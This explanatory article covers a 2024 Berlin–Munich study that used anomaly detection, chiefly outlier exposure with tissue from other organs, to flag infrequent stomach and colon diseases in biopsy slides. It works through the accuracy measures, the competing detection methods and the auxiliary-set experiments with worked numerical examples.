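# Detecting infrequent stomach and colon diseases in biopsies with AI not trained on them

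## What was reported, and why do infrequent diseases defeat ordinary diagnostic AI?

Pathologists diagnose many stomach and colon diseases from biopsies, small pieces of tissue that a doctor removes through an endoscope. AI systems can recognise common biopsy results because hospitals have plenty of examples to train them on, but they do much worse with the many infrequent diseases. In 2024, researchers in Berlin and Munich reported a system that learns what the common results look like and flags anything that differs from them, an approach called anomaly detection.

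*AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics* (2024) reports that its best model reached an AUROC of 95.0% for stomach biopsies and 91.0% for colon biopsies. This means that if one slide with an unusual finding and one with a common finding are picked at random, the model gives the unusual slide the higher score about 95 times in 100 for the stomach and 91 times in 100 for the colon. The unusual findings included many cancers, some of them spread from other organs. The researchers trained the model to separate common stomach and colon tissue from other kinds of tissue, without any labelled examples of these diseases. They tested it on slides that pathologists had already diagnosed, not on live cases.

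The preprint of the study went online on 21 June 2024, and Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues (2024) published the work under the same title in the journal *NEJM AI* on 18 October 2024. It returned to the news on 30 September 2026, when 2 Minute Medicine, a website that summarises medical research, ran Cheng's *Artificial intelligence (AI) capable of identifying uncommon gastrointestinal pathologies* (2026). That digest summarises the 2024 study by Dippel and colleagues and reports no new experiment. It describes a model that found unfamiliar cancers in gastrointestinal biopsies with high accuracy but missed some subtle changes. Dippel co-authored another pathology paper in June 2026, which BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind much of this work, announced, but it is about how far large pathology models react to the hospital a slide comes from. The group does not appear to have published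 a follow-up test of the biopsy system by early December 2026.

### From biopsy to diagnosis

After the endoscopy, laboratory staff cut the tissue into slices thin enough for light to pass through and stain them with two dyes. Haematoxylin colours the cell nuclei blue to purple, and eosin colours most of the rest pink. A pathologist looks at the stained slices under a microscope, describes the visible changes in writing and then gives a final diagnosis.

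The pathologist also has a request form from the treating doctor, often with little on it. In *Duodenal Biopsy Audit*, Shenoy, James and colleagues (2025) reviewed every biopsy of the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine, that a large Cambridge hospital received in 18 months. In 227 of them the pathologist had reported only "intraepithelial lymphocytosis", meaning too many of one type of white blood cell in the lining of the gut. This is more a description than a diagnosis. It fits coeliac disease and several other conditions, and the treating doctor has to work out which one the patient has. Coeliac disease turned out to be the cause in 33 of the 227 cases. For 23 of them the hospital had received no clinical information.

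Researchers measure AI against pathologists' diagnoses, which are themselves imperfect. Shenoy and colleagues put disagreement between pathologists at 3–6% across all kinds of biopsy, but it is far higher for some tasks. Two pathologists sorting duodenal biopsies into normal, coeliac or indeterminate disagree about 20% of the time. The preprint gives a range of 0.1% to 10% for diagnostic errors in pathology, which is probably so wide largely because studies define errors differently.

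Pathologists are also scarce. Shenoy and colleagues cite an average of 14 per million people across 162 countries. In the United Kingdom, only 3% of pathology departments had enough staff to meet demand in 2018, and 10.8% of consultant posts were vacant in 2021. These figures are several years old, but the audit still describes the shortage as global. One effect is that biopsies with a low risk of cancer wait longest, including the few that do contain cancer. Software that could pick those out early would therefore be useful.

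A scanner first turns the slide into a digital whole-slide image. The Berlin and Munich group worked at about half a micron per pixel, so one square centimetre of slide comes to 400 million pixels, far more than a neural network normally processes at once. The software therefore divides the image into small squares, called patches, and gives each an anomaly score, which is higher the less the patch looks like common tissue. It then combines these into one score for the slide and colours a map of the tissue to show the high-scoring areas, as BIFOLD's *AI in medicine* illustrates. The study used 17 million patches from 5,423 cases, about 3,100 per case. More than half of those cases (2,901) were slides used only for training, mostly from other organs.

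### What the accuracy figures measure

AUROC measures how often a model scores a slide with an infrequent disease higher than one with common findings. Suppose a model scores seven slides. Two show an infrequent disease and get scores of 0.9 and 0.5. The other five show common findings and get 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. There are ten ways to pair an infrequent-disease slide with a common one, and the infrequent-disease slide scores higher in all of them except the pair 0.5 and 0.6. The AUROC is therefore nine out of ten, or 90%. Random scoring would average 50%.

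A laboratory cannot act on an AUROC alone, because it must also choose how high a score has to be for a slide to count as suspicious. With a threshold of 0.45, the model flags the slides at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. These include both diseased slides, so sensitivity is 100%, and the model does not flag four of the five common slides, so specificity is 80%. With a threshold of 0.7, it flags only one slide, so sensitivity drops to 50% and specificity rises to 100%. The AUROC is 90% in both cases because the scores have not changed.

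An AUROC of 95.0% therefore does not mean that the model finds 95% of diseased biopsies, or that 95% of its flags are correct. The share of correct flags also depends on how common disease is. If 100 of 1,000 biopsies have infrequent findings, and the threshold gives 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, the model flags 90 of those 100 and 180 of the other 900. Two-thirds of the flags are false alarms, and the 730 unflagged biopsies include 10 diseased ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 biopsies were diseased, the same model would flag 9 of them and 198 others.

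### Why a fixed list of diagnoses fails

Most diagnostic AI sorts slides into a list of diagnoses its developers fixed before training, rather than scoring how unusual each slide is. The diseases outside that list are the difficult part of diagnosis. In LMU's *AI in medicine* (2024), Frederick Klauschen, who directs the Institute of Pathology at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich (LMU) and helped supervise the study, compares this to being a family doctor whose patients only ever have coughs, runny noses and sore throats.

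The trouble is in the arithmetic of the final step. A typical classifier computes one number for each diagnosis on its list, z₁ to z_K, and converts these numbers into percentages with a formula called softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The percentages always add up to 100, leaving nothing for a disease that is not on the list. Suppose the list holds normal tissue, chronic gastritis (long-standing inflammation of the stomach lining) and bacterial gastritis, and the slide shows a lymphoma, a cancer of white blood cells. The network might produce the numbers 1, 4 and 0. Softmax turns these into 5% for normal tissue, 94% for chronic gastritis and 2% for bacterial gastritis (the total is 101 because of rounding). The mistake is understandable, since both lymphoma and chronic gastritis fill the tissue with white blood cells.

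The 94% measures how much better gastritis fits than the other two options, not how confident we can be that the patient has gastritis. If all three numbers were ten lower, every diagnosis on the list would fit far worse, but the formula would still give 94%. A low percentage can indicate that a slide falls between two listed diagnoses, but the percentage is a poor guide to whether the slide belongs to any of them.

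Researchers have tried to build better measures of a model's uncertainty. Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022) published one attempt, *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*, about two years before the gastrointestinal study. Their classifier chose between two lung cancers, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. They ran each patch through the network 30 times, switching off a different random set of its units each time, and used the spread of the 30 answers as the uncertainty. Using only the training data, they then chose the uncertainty cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and treated predictions above it as low-confidence.

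This worked well for lung cancers. On an outside collection of slides, a standard model without the uncertainty measure was right for 85.3% of patients, while the new model's high-confidence predictions were right for 97.5%.

The team then gave the classifier 4,015 slides of tumours that were neither from the lung nor of either listed type, so both possible answers were always wrong. The model marked 3,153 slides (78.5%) as low-confidence. It labelled the other 862 (21.5%) with high confidence, 412 as squamous cell carcinoma and 450 as adenocarcinoma.

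This is an improvement on an ordinary two-way classifier, which would have misdiagnosed all 4,015 tumours. But a laboratory would still have received 862 wrong diagnoses marked as reliable. Low confidence also doesn't single out foreign tissue. About 18% of predictions across the lung cancer experiments were low-confidence too, so the flag mixes slides that are hard to classify with slides that should never have reached the classifier. The 21.5% rate can't be assumed to hold for stomach and colon biopsies, which have a different list of diagnoses and different look-alikes.

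The preprint also cites a cautionary result from Linmans and colleagues, who trained a large set of models to tell normal lymph node from breast cancer that had spread there. They then tested whether the models' uncertainty could be used to detect lymphoma, which the models had not been trained on. The best of them reached an AUROC of 81.02%, which means that when a lymphoma sample was paired with a sample of a familiar type, the model was more uncertain about the familiar one in about one pair in five.

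### Why not make the list longer?

Adding the missing diseases to the list is hard because each has very few slides. Ten findings account for about 90% of cases in the study's data. The six stomach findings are normal tissue and five forms of gastritis. The four colon findings are normal tissue, low-grade adenomas (benign growths that can turn into cancer), hyperplastic polyps and sessile serrated lesions. The remaining cases are spread across many other diagnoses. The counts below come from the preprint's tables for the Charité, the Berlin university hospital that supplied the main collection.

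| | Stomach | Colon |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent diagnoses | 6 | 4 |
| Slides with a frequent diagnosis | 961 | 1,012 |
| Infrequent diagnoses | 33 | 22 |
| Slides with an infrequent diagnosis | 100 | 100 |
| Infrequent diagnoses with only one slide | 17 | 6 |

The abstract gives the number of infrequent disease entities as 56, slightly more than the 55 listed in the Charité tables, counting a disease twice if it occurs in both organs. These diseases are not all rare in the population. The largest infrequent group in the colon is ordinary colorectal cancer, with 23 slides, followed by ulcerative colitis with 15. Other diagnoses have only one slide each, including colon damage caused by the drug sevelamer and a urinary tract cancer that had spread to the stomach.

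Even to collect 200 slides of infrequent diseases, the researchers had to take 74 from archives going back to 2000. The 90-to-10 split therefore partly reflects how they assembled the data, not just how often these diseases appear in a normal week.

The Cambridge audit gives a cleaner count, although it covers a different part of the gut, the duodenum. Shenoy and colleagues excluded no biopsies, and their 6,245 were similarly skewed towards a few common diagnoses. Normal tissue made up 73.76% and the coeliac spectrum 8.84%. Cancers and their flat precursors made up 0.64%, or 40 biopsies. There were six lymphomas and four neuroendocrine tumours (growths of hormone-producing cells), and seven diagnoses appeared exactly once.

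Suppose a developer wanted 100 examples of each disease to train a classifier, which is a modest number. At the Cambridge rate, collecting that many lymphomas would take 25 years, and each of the seven single-case diagnoses would take about 150. The developer would also want more examples for testing.

Uneven numbers of slides per diagnosis also cause problems. When Dolezal and colleagues trained their lung classifier with ten slides of one cancer for every slide of the other, its accuracy fell, and restricting it to high-confidence predictions no longer helped. The Charité colon collection is even more uneven, with 507 slides of normal tissue and one of squamous cell carcinoma. Training on whichever unusual diseases a hospital happens to have is also risky because, according to the preprint, a detector trained on only some kinds of anomaly tends to become biased towards those kinds and do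 poorly on others.

Pooling hospital archives would help a good deal with diseases like lymphoma, but someone would still have to find and check the slides, and the pooled set would mix stains and scanners from many laboratories. More fundamentally, the list of possible diagnoses has no natural end. When the researchers collected a further 349 slides in Munich to test their system, the stomach slides included an ovarian cancer that had spread there, and the colon slides included a lung cancer that had spread. Neither diagnosis was among those the Charité in Berlin had supplied for that organ. A classifier trained on every diagnosis in the Berlin collection would have misclassified the ovarian cancer.

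## How can a model flag a disease it was not trained on?

Anomaly detection must measure how much a new patch differs from familiar tissue. Choosing that measure is difficult because normal patches also differ from one another. *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics* compares three methods. Nearest-neighbour scoring measures the distance from a patch to the most similar patches with frequent findings. One-class fine-tuning first trains the network to place patches with frequent findings closer together, then measures the same distance. Outlier exposure trains a classifier to separate frequent stomach or colon findings from other tissue, mostly from other organs. This method produced the AUROCs of 95.0% and 91.0%.

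### From a slide to a score

Much of a scanned slide is empty glass, so the software first traces the outline of the tissue. It cuts the area inside the outline into patches at 20x magnification and discards any patch that is more than 80% background.

It then evens out the colours. Two slides of the same tissue can look different because the laboratories used different stains or because one slide spent longer in storage. The software measures the average and the spread of each colour channel in a patch and shifts both to match the average frequent finding. Reinhard and colleagues devised this method in 2001. For each pixel:

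new value = target average + (old value − patch average) × (target spread / patch spread)

If a colour channel in the patch has an average of 120 and a spread of 20, and the target average and spread are 150 and 30, the formula changes a pixel value of 140 to 180. A patch can be dark because of a heavy stain or because nuclei fill it. The formula corrects both in the same way, so it removes some real differences in colour, though it preserves the shapes of cells and glands.

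The model gives each patch an anomaly score. A single score can depend on how the patch happens to be cropped and coloured, so the software makes ten versions of the patch with random crops and colour changes, scores them all and takes the average. On the Berlin slides, averaging changed the slide AUROC by less than half a percentage point.

The slide's score is the average of its highest-scoring 10% of patches. Suppose a stomach biopsy has 30 patches and a small lymphoma covers three of them. Those three score 0.94, 0.88 and 0.79, and the other 27 average 0.12. Ten per cent of 30 is three patches, so the slide scores (0.94 + 0.88 + 0.79) / 3 = 0.87. If the laboratory has set its threshold at 0.60, the software flags the slide.

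In a slide with chronic gastritis, the three highest patches score 0.45, 0.38 and 0.31, and the other 27 average 0.18. The slide's score is the average of the top three, 0.38, which is below the threshold. Averaging all 30 patches would have given the gastritis slide 0.20 and the lymphoma slide 0.195, wrongly ranking the gastritis slide higher. Using only the highest patch could cause false alarms. For example, a fold in normal tissue might score 0.97 while the next two patches score 0.20 and 0.16. The highest patch alone would trigger a false alarm, but the average of the three, 0.44, would not.

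A real case in this study has about 3,100 patches, and its score is an average over roughly 310 of them. If a lesion covers far fewer patches than that, the average also includes ordinary tissue.

To draw a heatmap, a coloured map of high-scoring areas, the software cuts the slide into patches that overlap by 75 pixels. It averages the scores where patches overlap, which smooths the map. The heatmap does not show which disease is present, so the pathologist still has to work out what is unusual about the highlighted area.

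### Why redrawing the tissue failed

Many earlier anomaly detectors in pathology tried to redraw the image. An autoencoder, for example, is a network that compresses a patch into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the patch from that list. Developers train it only on familiar tissue and expect it to rebuild unfamiliar tissue badly. The anomaly score is the average squared difference between the original pixel values, x₁ to x_n, and the rebuilt ones, x̂₁ to x̂_n:

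s(x) = [(x₁ − x̂₁)² + … + (x_n − x̂_n)²] / n

Dippel and colleagues trained an autoencoder that compressed each patch to 512 numbers. Its slide AUROC was 63.73% for the stomach and 65.58% for the colon, compared with 94.40% and 91.49% for outlier exposure. The outlier exposure figures differ slightly from the headline ones because the team used a single split of the data for its side experiments. On individual stomach patches, the autoencoder scored 51.33%, barely better than chance.

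Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, explain how an autoencoder can fail to flag an image unlike any it was trained on. Suppose each image consists of only two numbers, and the training images are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). Because the two numbers are always equal, the autoencoder can store one and write it out twice. It then rebuilds (100, 100) perfectly and gives it an anomaly score of zero, although that image is far from all the training data. The image (2, 3) is much closer, but it is rebuilt as (2.5, 2.5) and gets a score of 0.25. Bouman and Heskes prove that simple linear autoencoders always rebuild some images far from the training data perfectly, and they found the same behaviour in experiments with more complex autoencoders.

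Something similar may have happened with the biopsies. A tumour contains much the same components as healthy tissue (blue nuclei, pink fibres, pale gaps) in a different arrangement, so a network that can reconstruct the components may reconstruct the tumour too. Dippel and colleagues did not test this explanation. They suggest another, which is that the frequent findings vary greatly. In factory inspection, where autoencoders are popular, normal items such as good screws look much alike.

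Tissue's repetitive patterns and the blurry boundary between normal and abnormal also make it difficult for general-purpose detectors, according to *Quantitative Benchmarking of Anomaly Detection Methods in Digital Pathology* (2025), a comparison of 23 methods. The biopsy study tried only a simple autoencoder, so more advanced ones might do better, although the team expected the usual refinements to bring only small gains.

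### Measuring distance from familiar tissue

Nearest-neighbour scoring compares embeddings instead of pixels. The software computes an embedding for every frequent patch and stores it. When a new patch arrives, the software finds the k stored embeddings closest to it. Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen (2020), in *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection*, use the average squared distance to them as the score:

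s(x) = [‖f(x) − f(x₁)‖² + … + ‖f(x) − f(x_k)‖²] / k

Here f(x) is the embedding of the new patch, and x₁ to x_k are its nearest frequent patches. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, the new patch sat at (4, 5), and its two nearest neighbours were at (4, 3) and (1, 1). The squared distances are 4 and 25, so the score is their mean, 14.5. Using the nearest patches instead of the average of all frequent patches suits tissue that comes in several familiar forms, because a patch of bacterial gastritis only has to resemble other bacterial gastritis.

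Bergman and colleagues also found that nearest neighbours outperformed a then-popular method on images of white blood cells, with an AUROC of 82.9% against 60.5%. The other method trains a network to predict how far an image has been rotated, and treats poor predictions as a sign of an anomaly. This works for photographs of things with a right way up, such as cars and horses, but cells under a microscope have no right way up.

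Nearest-neighbour scoring needs no further training, but it depends entirely on the embeddings. The best embeddings in the biopsy study came from a network called CTransPath. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer-based unsupervised contrastive learning for histopathological image classification*, trained it without diagnoses on about 15 million patches from public slide collections covering more than 25 parts of the body. They made two altered copies of each patch and trained the network to give the copies similar embeddings and different patches different ones.

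This training method has a flaw with tissue because it would push apart two patches from different patients even if they showed the same kind of gland. Wang and colleagues therefore kept a memory of earlier patches, looked up the ones most similar to the current patch and treated those as matches too.

Nearest-neighbour scoring worked much better with embeddings from CTransPath than with embeddings from a network trained on everyday photographs. The slide AUROC rose from 73.94% to 95.09% for the stomach and from 66.42% to 90.39% for the colon. The scoring rule was the same, so nearly all of the gain came from embeddings that describe tissue better.

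CTransPath learned to describe tissue in general, and nobody designed it to separate frequent findings from infrequent ones. One-class fine-tuning tries to adapt it. Reiss, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *PANDA*, set out the version that the biopsy team followed. Training pulls the embeddings of frequent patches towards a fixed centre c, usually their average position at the start, by minimising the sum of their squared distances from it:

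L = Σ ‖ψ(x) − c‖²

The symbol ψ(x) stands for the network's embedding of x, which changes during training. Training is meant to move the embeddings of frequent patches inwards together, while those of anomalies, which are not used in training, stay further out.

A network can easily make L zero by giving every image the embedding c. Frequent tissue and cancer would then have the same embedding, so the detector could not tell them apart. Reiss and colleagues call this collapse. When they trained on photographs, the anomalies first moved away from c relative to the normal images, but later moved to c as well. To prevent this, they stopped training early or penalised changes to the parts of the network that mattered most in its original training.

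Dippel and colleagues used other brakes. They froze the early layers of the network, capped the size of each training step and kept the network's internal normalisation statistics fixed. They then scored patches by nearest neighbours as before, with the adapted embeddings:

s(x) = [‖ψ(x) − ψ(x₁)‖² + … + ‖ψ(x) − ψ(x_k)‖²] / k

For CTransPath, the AUROC on individual patches rose from 87.16% to 89.56% for the stomach and from 84.30% to 86.24% for the colon, but the slide AUROC fell to 93.52% for the stomach and 88.93% for the colon. This can happen because the slide score uses only the highest-scoring tenth of patches, so a few patches of frequent findings with unusually high scores can lower the slide AUROC a lot.

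A single centre is also a crude summary of six kinds of stomach finding. A newer alternative is to use one centre per class. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) applies this idea to tissue from drug-safety studies. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an embedding f lies from a class average μ, taking into account how the class normally varies:

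d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

The matrix Σ describes the variation within a class. A departure of a given size counts for more in a direction where the class varies little than in one where it varies a lot. The anomaly score is the distance to the nearest class.

### Learning from other organs

Outlier exposure works differently. It turns anomaly detection into a task with right and wrong answers: does this patch come from a frequent finding, or from the auxiliary slides? The network computes one number, z(x), for each patch and converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

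s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z(x)))

Training pushes the score towards 0 for frequent patches and towards 1 for auxiliary patches. The penalty, called cross-entropy, is −log(1 − s(x)) for a frequent patch and −log s(x) for an auxiliary one. For an auxiliary patch, the penalty is 0.11 at a score of 0.9 and 2.30 at a score of 0.1, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Each training step used 32 patches, half frequent and half auxiliary, and training a model took less than a day on one graphics processor.

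Treating anomaly detection as classification is an old idea. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel worked out the theory in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (2005). A model can be trained to tell familiar data from random noise without assuming anything about what anomalies look like, but images have so many pixels that even an enormous number of noise images would leave most possible images uncovered.

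Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used real images instead and gave the method its name. They started with the kind of classifier that has a fixed list of answers, and addressed its habit of giving confident answers to images that belong nowhere on the list. They kept training it on the listed classes, but also showed it a large, varied set of unrelated images and trained it to spread its percentages evenly over the list for those. With three diagnoses on the list, the target for an unrelated image would be 33% each. The full objective was:

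L = average of −log p_y(x) over listed images + λ × average of H(U, p(x′)) over auxiliary images

Here p_y(x) is the percentage for the correct class, and H(U, p(x′)) is a penalty that grows as the percentages for an auxiliary image x′ become less even. λ sets the penalty's weight, and they used 0.5 for images.

Training with auxiliary images raised the AUROC for spotting unfamiliar images from 89.3% to 97.8% in a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten kinds. At a threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar images, the share of familiar images wrongly flagged fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. The auxiliary images did not have to resemble the anomalies in the test. For example, a network that read house numbers got better at detecting emojis when its auxiliary images were photographs of ordinary scenes.

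The variety of auxiliary images mattered more than their number. Hendrycks and colleagues got an average precision score of 78.5% with ten classes of auxiliary photographs and 85.1% with 30, but adding more classes hardly improved the score. Familiar images with added noise did not work as auxiliary images, because the network memorised what the noise looked like. They also warned that a network may learn any easy cue that separates the two training sets. With slides, such a cue could be the colour of a stain.

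*Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) simplified the method to the two-way classifier that the biopsy study later used. Liznerski, Ruff, Müller and Kloft worked on both studies. The classifier reached 97.7% on a standard test with 30 kinds of photograph, even though no collection of auxiliary images can include every possible anomaly. The best of the compared detectors that used no auxiliary images reached 91.6%, and the classifier needed only about 256 random auxiliary images to overtake it.

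The approach performed poorly when the anomalies were subtle and the auxiliary images were irrelevant. With random photographs as its auxiliary set, the classifier scored about 66% at finding manufacturing defects such as damaged screws, while the best specialised method scored about 99%. Many diseases also change the appearance of tissue only subtly, which is a good reason to use tissue images as the auxiliary set.

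According to the preprint, nobody had yet tried outlier exposure in histopathology. The closest precedent was a study of fatty liver disease in mice by Zingman and colleagues, who also used tissue from other organs, but only to train better embeddings. They then scored the liver tissue with a one-class method.

### What the score measures

The cross-entropy penalty determines what an ideal outlier-exposure network would compute. Take all the patches with some particular appearance x. Let q_freq(x) be how common that appearance is among the frequent patches, and q_aux(x) how common it is among the auxiliary ones. The network has to give all of these patches the same score s. Since training draws equally from both sets, their contribution to the average penalty is:

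J(s) = −½ q_freq(x) log(1 − s) − ½ q_aux(x) log s

To find the score with the lowest penalty, set the derivative to zero:

½ q_freq(x) / (1 − s) − ½ q_aux(x) / s = 0

Multiplying out gives s × q_freq(x) = (1 − s) × q_aux(x), and therefore:

s(x) = q_aux(x) / (q_aux(x) + q_freq(x))

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive the same result for any mix of the two sets. The ideal score is the probability that a patch with this appearance came from the auxiliary set. It measures how much a patch resembles the auxiliary images relative to the frequent ones, which is different from measuring how rare it is. Some invented counts, per 100,000 patches in each set, show the difference:

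| Appearance | Frequent patches | Auxiliary patches | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stomach glands | 2,000 | 20 | 0.01 |
| Unusual but harmless stomach feature | 10 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Smooth muscle | 500 | 500 | 0.50 |
| Dense sheets of identical cells | 10 | 90 | 0.90 |

The harmless feature scores 0.09 and the dense sheets of cells score 0.90, although they are equally rare among the frequent patches. Scoring them differently is mostly an advantage, because biopsies contain many rare features that do not matter. But a dangerous change also gets a low score if it looks more like frequent tissue than like anything in the auxiliary slides.

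Muscle and connective tissue occur in almost every organ, so they appear in both training sets and would score about 0.5 even when normal. Dippel and colleagues therefore removed auxiliary patches whose embeddings were too similar to those of frequent patches. If that cut the 500 auxiliary muscle patches in the table to 25, the ideal score for muscle would fall to 0.05. The removal was probably incomplete, since the team noticed that smooth muscle still tended to score slightly higher than the lining of the gut.

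Drawing equal numbers of patches from the two sets keeps the formula simple but does not affect how the patches rank. With nine auxiliary patches for every frequent one, muscle would score 0.90 instead of 0.50. Every other score would rise too, but the order would stay the same, so the patch AUROC would not change. The slide AUROC could change a little, because averaging the top patches depends on their scores as well as their order.

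Measuring an image's rarity directly is a poor way to detect unfamiliar images. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a model to estimate how probable an image is, using small photographs of animals and vehicles. The model rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than the animal and vehicle photographs. Its AUROC for detecting the house numbers was 15.8%, far worse than chance. Exposing the model to auxiliary images raised the AUROC to 75.8%.

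Better estimates of probability would not fully solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that how rare something appears depends on how it is measured. Suppose the widths of cell nuclei are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that no width is rarer than another. If we describe the same nuclei by the square of their width, as we would for area, the small ones crowd into a narrow range, and the density at a width of 0.1 is ten times the density at a width of 1. The large nuclei now look rare, although only the measurement has changed. A ratio of q_freq and q_aux avoids this, because switching from width to area multiplies both by the same factor, which cancels.

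Bitterwolf and colleagues connect the two approaches. Scoring images by probability alone ranks them the same way as an ideal classifier trained to distinguish the training images from uniform random noise. This is in effect outlier exposure with noise as the auxiliary set. Noise is very uninformative for this purpose because a network can learn to tell it from tissue without learning anything about disease.

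The formula gives no ideal score for a disease whose appearance occurs in neither set, because q_freq and q_aux are both zero and the score is zero divided by zero. The network still produces a number, based on whatever features it learned for telling the two sets apart. The derivation does not guarantee that this number will be high, though this is the case that matters most for infrequent diseases. Success depends on whether disease also changes the features that separate stomach tissue from other tissue, such as the shape and spacing of glands. That seems plausible for many cancers, since they destroy the normal arrangement of glands. Real networks also only approximate the ideal score, even for tissue they were trained on.

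The overview figure accompanying BIFOLD's announcement of the study shows frequent findings inside a compact boundary, with everything outside it counted as an anomaly. A standard classifier does not guarantee such a compact boundary. Liznerski and colleagues explain that the classifier's final step draws a flat boundary through the embeddings. Frequent tissue lies on one side, but that side extends without limit, so a very strange patch could land there too.

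They proposed a variant called hypersphere classification that does enclose the frequent findings. It uses the distance of an embedding φ(x) from a fixed centre, here zero:

s(x) = 1 − exp(−‖φ(x)‖²)

A frequent patch near the centre scores close to 0, and the score approaches 1 as the distance grows in any direction. Dippel and colleagues tried this scoring method on the biopsies and found no real benefit over the plain classifier. Its slide AUROC was 93.40% for the stomach and 91.55% for the colon, compared with 94.40% and 91.49% for the plain classifier. A smaller network trained from scratch was also competitive, so starting from CTransPath was not necessary. Having enough slides of frequent findings and a suitable auxiliary set mattered far more than the type of network or the training penalty.

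## Which images did it learn from, and had it seen any disease?

Dippel and colleagues trained their outlier-exposure models on slides from the Charité in Berlin. The frequent findings came from 961 stomach slides and 1,012 colon slides, but the team excluded 321 of the colon slides, which showed low-grade adenomas. Colon tissue changes gradually from normal to low-grade adenoma, high-grade adenoma and cancer, and patches from different stages can look very similar. Training on low-grade adenomas might therefore have led the model to give low scores to early cancers too. Low-grade adenomas still got low scores and did not cause false alarms, because they closely resemble the deep part of normal colon glands.

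The auxiliary slides, which stood in for unknown anomalies, included both healthy and diseased tissue:

| Organ | Auxiliary slides | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 599 | 20.6% |
| Kidney | 459 | 15.8% |
| Liver | 402 | 13.9% |
| Lung | 401 | 13.8% |
| Small intestine | 283 | 9.8% |
| Breast | 204 | 7.0% |
| Other, mixed | 553 | 19.1% |
| Total | 2,901 | 100% |

The colon and stomach models each also trained on tissue from the other organ as an anomaly. This tissue probably came from the Berlin stomach and colon slides already in the study, because those slides, the auxiliary slides and the Munich test slides account for all 5,423 cases. The same patch of stomach lining could therefore count as familiar for the stomach model and anomalous for the colon model.

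On average, eight of the 16 auxiliary patches in each training step came from the gut (the small intestine and either the stomach or the colon) and eight from other organs. Without this balancing, prostate, kidney, liver and lung patches would have dominated.

To find the auxiliary patches that were too similar to frequent ones, the team calculated the cosine similarity of their embeddings, a and b:

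cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. If the cut-off for removing a patch is too high, the same kind of muscle stays in both sets with opposite labels, but if it is too low, the software also removes glands from the small intestine, which are useful because they look a lot like colon.

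### Swapping the auxiliary slides

To find out how much the auxiliary set mattered, the team retrained the models with other sets and tested them on the Berlin slides. The table gives the AUROCs in per cent.

| Auxiliary set | Colon patches | Colon slides | Stomach patches | Stomach slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 50.72 | 52.17 | 55.91 | 75.21 |
| Public cancer slides | 78.84 | 82.73 | 80.73 | 88.80 |
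| Charité kidney | 85.13 | 86.78 | 85.47 | 88.32 |
| Charité breast | 84.98 | 88.96 | 87.13 | 89.90 |
| Charité mixed organs | 86.09 | 88.48 | 88.34 | 93.53 |
| Small intestine | 90.41 | 91.74 | 89.54 | 92.44 |
| Stomach (for the colon model) | 90.73 | 91.61 | – | – |
| Colon (for the stomach model) | – | – | 88.48 | 90.99 |
| Full set | 90.38 | 91.49 | 90.90 | 94.40 |

With photographs as the auxiliary set, the colon model did little better than guessing. Using 336 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public archive of tumour samples, worked much better. These slides showed cancers of the breast, bile duct, oesophagus, lung, pancreas, prostate and uterus. The team avoided the archive's stomach and colon cancers because they might have included the anomalies the models were supposed to detect without having been trained on them.

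The Charité's mixed slides worked better still. That set was almost nine times as large as the TCGA set, included more healthy tissue and came from the same hospital as the frequent findings. The number of slides and the variety of organs can't explain the whole gap, because the Charité breast set, with only 204 slides of one organ, still did about six percentage points better on colon patches than the 336 TCGA slides of seven cancers. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in how laboratories prepare slides. Slides prepared elsewhere look different, so a model can tell them from Charité slides without learning much about tissue. The TCGA slides also showed mostly cancer, which may have limited what the model could learn from them.

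Training on tissue similar to the gut helped a lot. For the colon, training on the small intestine alone or the stomach alone did as well as training on the full set. The full set was clearly better only for the stomach, where it reached 94.40% on slides, compared with 92.44% for the small intestine alone. Each result comes from one split of the slides into training and test sets, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

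Training on a variety of organs had a less consistent effect. The mixed set did better than kidney alone by about five points on stomach slides, but by only one point on colon patches. Breast alone did slightly better than the mixed set on colon slides. The mixed set also did worse on the colon than small intestine alone, although it included small-intestine slides. This may be because those slides made up less than a tenth of the set, so training mostly involved easier comparisons, such as colon against liver.

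### Why easy images teach so little

When the team used photographs, the training penalty fell rapidly after the first few steps. A low penalty sounds like success, but it also means that the network has little left to correct. For an auxiliary image with score s, the penalty −log s changes with z, the network's output before conversion to a score, at this rate:

d(−log s) / dz = −(1 − s)

The size of each correction is proportional to this rate. At the start of training, a typical score is 0.5, so the rate's size is 0.5. Once the score reaches 0.999, the rate's size is 0.001, or 500 times smaller. For a frequent patch, the rate is s, so corrections also shrink as its score approaches zero.

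A network can reach such scores from colour alone, because stained tissue is pink and purple and most photographs are not. Training then nearly stops before the network has learned anything about glands or cells. A lymphoma is also pink and purple, so the network gives it the same low score as gastritis.

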